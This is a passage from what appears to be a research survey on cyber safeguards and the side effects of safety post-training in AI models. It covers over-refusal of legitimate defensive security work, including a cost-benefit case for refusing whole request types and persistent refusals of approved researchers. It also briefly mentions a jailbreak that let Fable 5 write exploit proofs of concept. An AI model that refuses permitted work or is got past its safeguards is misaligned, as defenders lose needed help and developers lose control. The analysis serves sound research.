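Rerouting also complicates the measures that Li and colleagues use. When Opus 4.8 answers instead, the user still gets a usable reply, so coverage stays high, but the quality is that of the weaker model. Someone who does not notice the switch might conclude that Fable 5 is poor at security. Independent testers ran into this problem on the benchmark ProgramBench, where Fable 5 handed over to the other model at a rate of 100%, so a score there would be little evidence of Fable 5's own ability.

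Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June after the US government imposed export controls over a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. People familiar with the matter told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the jailbreak let Fable 5 write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a flaw and that defenders often use to understand and fix it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5 returned around 1 July with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the classifier also blocks.

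### Trained refusals and filters compared

Results from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that they rely on different layers of protection for advanced security requests. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals came from the model, not OpenAI's external filters. Anthropic ran a comparable check on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, which tests how well a model plans and carries out multistage cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results for 50 trials at each level of access.

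| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Opus 5.5 completed 68% of the trials with Red Team Access, almost the same as the 67.6% it completed with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Trained refusals can therefore account for at most the third of trials that it did not complete. If training had taught Opus 5.5 to refuse this kind of work as firmly as GPT-5.6 Sol does, it would have kept refusing after Anthropic relaxed the filters. However, the two companies used different requests, and neither set represents everyday defensive work.

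At OpenAI too, filters may matter more for everyday work. The company says its external safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and that removing them helps with tasks such as investigating incidents.

A developer can relax a filter for one customer while keeping it for everyone else, without changing the model's skills, but removing a trained refusal requires another model. OpenAI's earlier attempt, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and approved researchers complained of persistent refusals. OpenAI had to train GPT-5.6-Cyber to reduce them further, and its vulnerability reports got somewhat worse as a result.

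### Access for verified defenders

Both companies now offer fewer restrictions to people who can prove their identity. This check takes place before the conversation, so an attacker cannot pass it just by writing a different prompt, as they might with a typed claim of authority.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders access to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters, and Daybreak Red adds the models trained specifically for security. OpenAI verifies identities and monitors use. Since September 2026, it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys.

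Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access introduced in October. Defense Access covers malware analysis, incident investigation and the study of vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds attacks on systems that the customer has permission to test, although filters still block acts such as deploying ransomware. Specialized Access is for organisations that test power grids, telecom networks and other systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets. Anthropic and the US government review each applicant for this tier together.

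Membership does not remove every obstacle for defenders. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, which is too slow for a team that discovers an intrusion and has not yet applied. Reviews for Red Team Access may take weeks, and individual researchers are not eligible for it. Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and a security team may be unwilling to share details of its own weaknesses.

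The CyScenarioBench results do not show how well Defense Access works for defenders. The test consists of cyber operations, so Anthropic probably wanted the filters to stop most of the 46 trials they blocked. A useful test of that tier would measure how often the filters interrupt someone analysing malware or investigating a break-in.

### The case for refusing some legitimate requests

Developers present some of these refusals as deliberate. Anthropic says that its generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work" to limit what malicious users can do. It still permits some uses, including code review and searching one's own source code for vulnerabilities, and says it is working to reduce false positives for secure coding. It also accepted "overly broad safeguards" so that it could release Fable 5 early, though that remark was about biology and chemistry.

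A simple calculation shows why a developer might refuse a type of request that mostly comes from defenders. Let $p$ be the chance that the request comes from an attacker, $h$ the harm done by helping an attacker, and $b$ the benefit of helping a defender. Refusing is better on average when $p\,h>(1-p)\,b$, or

$$p>\frac{b}{b+h}$$

If helping an attacker does 100 times as much harm as helping a defender does good, answering a type of security request does more harm than good once just over 0.99% of those requests come from attackers. A developer who believed that the share was 2% would therefore refuse them all. If that estimate were right, 98% of the refusals would fall on legitimate users and count as over-refusals, but refusing everyone would still do less harm than answering everyone.

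The result depends on $b$ and $h$, and critics and defenders of the restrictions disagree about both. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the practical alternative to Fable 5 with its filters was Opus 4.8 for every request, not Mythos 5 for everyone. On this view, a user whom the filters send back to Opus about 5% of the time is better off than before, and $b$ is small because a blocked defender loses only the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The argument is convincing for most users, but security researchers' requests trigger the filters far more than 5% of the time, so the new model may bring them almost no benefit.

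The harm $h$ should include only what an attacker could not have done with another tool. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use models without safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) notes that some researchers make the same objection to the limits on Daybreak Blue. It cites reports that attackers can use open-weight models (models anyone can download) with their refusals removed. The objection is strong where a freely available model can do the same task, but weak where the restricted model is much more capable, since the restriction then denies attackers something they cannot get elsewhere.

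*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating each request on how much it would contribute to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defence, and how often legitimate users need it. The ratings depend on the technical content, not the user's stated purpose. Campbell and colleagues instead want models to reason about intent and authorisation. Under the content-based approach, an attacker gains nothing by lying about their purpose. However, the approach cannot distinguish an attacker from a defender who needs the same code, which is the case that identity checks are meant to handle.

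OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, released in November 2026, describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that the researcher sets. OpenAI says the model outperforms its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks, even where Astra does not refuse. Such training could reduce the need to refuse whole categories of work, but it relies on the researcher having the right to set the scope. For now, OpenAI offers the model only to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers.

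## Explanations for the side effects

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could produce these side effects, and more than one can operate in the same model. Training may overwrite a skill, narrow the range of features the model uses, change which task the model infers from a prompt, shift probability to unintended answers, teach refusal too broadly, or change mainly the start of each answer. Most of the evidence comes from small models trained with SFT or DPO, and none of the experiments involved a security task.

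### Forgetting and interference

A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update that makes preferred answers more likely can also change how it reads a malware report. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to be safe, compares $g_s$, the change in parameters that improves safety fastest, with $g_r$, the change that improves reasoning fastest. If their inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is zero or positive, a small step towards safety does not harm reasoning. If it is negative, the step lowers reasoning performance by an amount roughly proportional to the step's size.

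*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for a text. Suppose safety corresponds to one direction in the space of these numbers and a skill to another, with an angle $\alpha$ between them, and that training can shift the representation by at most $B$. The largest safety gain that leaves the skill unchanged is then $B\sin\alpha$. This equals the full gain, $B$, at 90 degrees and 87% of it at 60 degrees.

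Young defines the tax rate of a skill as $\cos^2\alpha$ and proposes measuring it before training to predict which skills training will weaken. But squaring removes the sign, so the tax rate doesn't distinguish gains from losses. A shift of length $B$ straight towards safety raises the skill by $B/2$ if $\alpha$ is 60 degrees and lowers it by $B/2$ if $\alpha$ is 120 degrees. The tax rate is 0.25 in both cases. Young treats an angle of zero as the hardest case, in which safety always reduces capability, although under the paper's definitions the two would rise together. A developer would need $\cos\alpha$ itself to predict a loss.

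The theory also predicts how losses change with model size. Some overlap arises only because a small model has to fit many unrelated features into limited space, and this overlap should shrink as models grow. Overlap between tasks that draw on the same knowledge should remain. (Young's example is persuasive and manipulative writing. Recognising a phishing email and writing one may be another.) Bai and colleagues' results fit the first prediction, since RLHF hurt their small models but not their large ones. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, however, conventional training lowered the MMLU scores of the 2B and 32B models by about the same amount, and staged training removed the loss in both. Young's theory can also explain this result, because a different reward gives a different safety direction. That flexibility makes the theory hard to refute, and Young reports no experiments.

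If conflicting updates cause the loss, removing the conflicting part should prevent it. In the simplest version, whenever $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is negative, the developer replaces $g_s$ with

$$g_s' = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

which no longer opposes $g_r$. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a related projection in reinforcement learning for safety. Niu and colleagues report better safety than existing methods with no loss of accuracy in mathematics, code or instruction following, though Young describes the same results as having exceptions in mathematics and coding.

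This is the most direct evidence for interference, because the researchers intervened on the proposed cause. A stricter test would also remove an equally large part of each update in a random direction, to check whether removing the conflict helped or whether any smaller step would have done the same. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, recommend weight averaging as a low-compute remedy for the whole alignment tax. As evidence for interference, it has the same weakness, because it shrinks every change that training made and so would reduce a loss from almost any cause.

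Projection also protects only what the developer measures. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the model's loss on reference data as a substitute for benchmark scores, because those are hard to constrain directly during training. Projection would protect phishing detection only if the reference data exercised similar skills.

### Representation collapse

Training might also narrow the range of features a model uses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, measure this with the effective rank of the internal representations:

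$$\frac{1}{d}\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $p_i$ is the share of the variation between tokens that lies along direction $i$. The value is 1 if the variation is equal in all directions and $1/d$ if it all lies along one. After each training stage, the researchers also gave the model a small, fixed amount of training on a new task and measured how well it learned.

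| Checkpoint | Score on target tasks | Effective rank | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 54.2 | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| General SFT | 62.8 | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics SFT | 67.5 | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| Code SFT | 66.9 | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety SFT | 70.1 | 0.58 | 60.7 |

The safety and mathematics stages each lowered the effective rank by 0.05, but the new-task score fell by 4.2 points in the safety stage, the largest fall of any stage, and by only 2.6 in the mathematics stage. Rank therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Safety training also came last in this sequence, when the model had already narrowed.

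The sequence includes no preference training, and the models had 1 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation does not show that narrowing causes poor learning. The new-task score measures how well a model learns rather than the skills it already has, so it matters most to security teams that plan to fine-tune an assistant on their own data. They may find a heavily post-trained model harder to fine-tune than its base version.

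### A skill that remains but goes unused

A model has to infer from the prompt what kind of answer to give. After training on thousands of requests for advice, it may treat "Is this email phishing?" as a request for tips on staying safe online. It would still be able to classify the email, and a clearer prompt or a little practice should get it to do so again. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kotha and colleagues in which a different prompt restored capabilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed.

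*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model still has its old knowledge after new training lowers its accuracy on old questions. The researchers taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then took copies of the model saved during that stage, retrained them for one pass through half of the old questions, and tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly all of these right, and a copy from the end of training got 96%. The two halves did not overlap, so the model must have kept the facts while its accuracy was near 10%.

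Palit and colleagues found both hidden and lost knowledge in a single training run. Their model first learned two sets of facts, A and B, and then trained only on new facts whose answers were of the same kind as B's. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. They traced the collapse to a shift, shared by all the model's representations, towards the kind of answer found in the new data. Subtracting this shift eliminated the collapse. The slow decline was real forgetting, caused by separate changes to individual facts. When the new answers resembled both A's and B's, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

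Preference data that is mostly long prose could hide one-word labels in the same way. Routing accuracy in Yuan's model fell and then partly recovered, which looks similar, and the steady rise in valid but wrong labels resembles the slow decline in Palit and colleagues' experiment. These resemblances are only suggestive, because neither Zheng's team nor Palit's used preference training, and a skill such as judging an email may not behave like a list of facts.

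Results from whole assistants are mixed. In Bai and colleagues' large models, worked examples removed the advantage of RLHF, which suggests that RLHF had mainly improved the models' ability to infer the task. But some of the declines in Laubrock's authorship test persisted under all three wordings of the prompt, so a simple misreading of one prompt would not explain them.

### Likelihood displacement and squeezing

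DPO trains a model to widen the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. The lost probability then goes to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

In an invented example, a model labels a file "harmless", "suspicious" or "malicious", and its training data rank "suspicious" above "malicious". All three scores depend on one internal number, the level of alarm. Raising it by 1 adds 1 to the score for "suspicious", adds 2 to the score for "malicious" and subtracts 1 from the score for "harmless". DPO can therefore raise "suspicious" relative to "malicious" by lowering the level of alarm, which also raises the score for "harmless".

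| Verdict | At the start | Alarm lowered by 1 | Alarm lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspicious" (preferred) | 80% | 65% | 23% |
| "Malicious" (rejected) | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| "Harmless" (in neither answer) | 5% | 30% | 77% |

The DPO loss improves throughout training because the preferred verdict goes from about 5 times to about 39 times as likely as the rejected one. Over the same period, the model comes to favour a third, unwanted verdict.

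Real models behave like this in simple tests. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, while the probability of other answers, including "Yes", rose. In a larger experiment, they used DPO to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In their theory, the drop comes from training pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers, by this measure, prevented the drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

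Squeezing is a related effect of pushing down an answer that is already unlikely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with showing that it appears even in a simple classifier. A step of size $\eta$ against the rejected answer $r$ changes the scores $z$ by

$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1-p_r), \qquad \Delta z_j = \eta\, p_j \quad \text{for every other answer } j$$

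so the answer that is already most likely gains the most. Suppose the model starts with "harmless" at 70%, "suspicious" at 20% and "malicious" at 10%. A step with $\eta = 2$ against "malicious" moves them to 90%, 9.5% and 0.5%. The preferred answer, "suspicious", has lost more than half its probability although nothing pushed against it directly.

In this one-word example, DPO would also push up "suspicious", which would more than make up for the loss. In longer answers, the upward and downward pushes act after different preceding words, so they do not necessarily cancel. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some reinforcement learning methods also push down answers in this way.

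Researchers disagree about which preference pairs cause the harm. Razin and colleagues blame pairs that are too similar, while *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, links squeezing to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart from good ones. Yuan's training data had tool-call pairs of the first kind and style pairs of the second, so training one model on each would show which of them damaged routing. Since Yuan's loss included the SFT term, either the term was not enough or something else caused the damage.

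*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that pushing down rejected answers may also help DPO generalise better than SFT. There is clear evidence that displacement occurs on the prompts used in training, but its role in losses on unrelated tasks is still a conjecture.

### Refusals that spread too widely

Refusal examples may teach a model to refuse more kinds of requests than the developer intended. If so, the share of requests it answers should drop most among those that resemble harmful ones, while the answers it does give should stay about as good. The Java repair results fit this explanation, since explicit security wording sharply reduced usable patches only from the model with its refusal training intact. The competition data also fit, since the meaning of a prompt predicted refusals much better than its keywords did.

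In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) made the stronger claim that refusals in the fine-tuning data damage a model's reasoning in general. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conversations from a chat app and a public dataset, once with refusals and other "aligned" answers and once without them. The study is old and used SFT, not RLHF, but few others have removed refusals from the training data and measured the effect on unrelated tasks.

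| Test | Llama 2 7B before fine-tuning | Trained with refusals | Trained without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.9 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 32.0 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| HumanEval | 14.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| DROP | 31.6 | 22.6 | 28.1 |

The paper reports that the model trained with refusals did 4% to 33% worse, but those percentages are relative to the lower score. Relative to the better model's score, the losses are 4% to 25%. The largest loss, on HumanEval, is also the least certain, because the test has only 164 problems and the two scores correspond to 15 and 20 solved problems. The gap of almost 4 points on MMLU, which has thousands of questions, is much stronger evidence.

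It is less clear that the refusals caused the gap. Removing them cut the dataset by about a third, and Bekbayev and colleagues did not train a comparison model on data with a random third removed. They had also found that training for more than one pass through the data made their models worse, so a smaller dataset could have helped by itself. They also do not report how often either model refused a test question. Few questions about reading or programming resemble a harmful request, so if refusal data did lower those scores, it may have done so by interfering with the model's abilities in general or by teaching it to give uninformative answers. Even without refusals, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original on HumanEval and DROP, so some other part of the training must have lowered those scores.

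### Changes in the first few tokens

Post-training may change mainly how an answer begins. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had an aligned model answer 1,000 questions, then checked at each token what the base model would have written next, given the same question and preceding text. In their main comparison, the aligned model's token was the base model's most likely token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were usually stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or part of refusals and disclaimers. The differences were larger near the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the differences between aligned and base models on harmful prompts were also concentrated in the first few tokens.

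If the rest of the answer is nearly unchanged, a suitable prompt or output format should recover much of what a model seems to have lost. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues showed that prompting can also substitute for alignment training. In their evaluation, base models given a system prompt and three worked examples matched or beat some aligned versions. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) links this kind of recovery to hidden knowledge, and argues that apparent forgetting is reversible because a model's adaptation to a task affects only the first few tokens of its output. Han's results on risk warnings also fit this explanation, since asking both models for answers of the same length removed most of the difference between them.

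Even a small share of changed tokens can change the content substantially. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the measurement on models trained to reason. After SFT, 78.9% of the tokens were still the base model's first choice, almost the same share as in the earlier study. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, changed the base model's choices less, but the tokens it changed were "not merely stylistic markers" and were closely tied to calculation and decisions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence for shallow alignment fits selected models but does not establish that post-training affects only style.

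In this measurement, the base model is also given the aligned model's answer up to each token. The results therefore show that the base model would often choose the same next token, but not that it would have written that answer on its own.

When a security tool requires a one-word verdict, "phishing" or "honest", the first token is the whole answer, so RLHF could reverse the verdict even if it changed only that token. The risk may be highest for borderline emails. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and aligned versions of three models of different sizes, including Llama 2 70B, and found that the two versions disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain.

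### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Five experiments would be enough to distinguish the six explanations from one another. Each experiment compares a model's results on a task outside the training data, such as phishing detection, before and after preference training.

| Experiment | What it would separate | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain briefly on some examples of the task and test on others. A hidden skill returns quickly, but an erased one does not. | Interference from changed task inference | Zheng and colleagues, on invented facts after SFT |
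| Train on the same preferred answers with and without the rejected ones. Displacement and squeezing need the rejected answers. | Displacement from the other five | *Understanding Negative Learning* removed the push against rejected answers early in training, but measured win rates |
| Replace the refusals in the training data with the same number of ordinary answers. The loss disappears if refusals caused it. | Broad refusals from interference, changed task inference and shallow change | Bekbayev and colleagues, who removed refusals without replacing them |
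| Add a penalty during training that keeps the model's representations from narrowing. The loss shrinks if narrowing caused it. | Representation collapse from interference, changed task inference, broad refusals and shallow change | Liu and colleagues, who tried such a penalty but focused on how well models learn new tasks |
| Ask for the verdict first, then for the evidence first and the verdict last. A change confined to the opening spares the late verdict. | Shallow change from interference and changed task inference | None known |

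In the second experiment, training on preferred answers alone usually changes a model by a different amount, so the researchers should compare versions that are equally far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, for example. In the last experiment, writing out the evidence may improve any model's verdict, so the researchers should measure how much preference training lowers accuracy in each format, rather than which format scores higher.

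Researchers outside the AI companies could run the first and last experiments now, using public checkpoints from before and after the DPO stage of OLMo 3. The other three require control over training, but a university could run them on a model of the size Yuan used.
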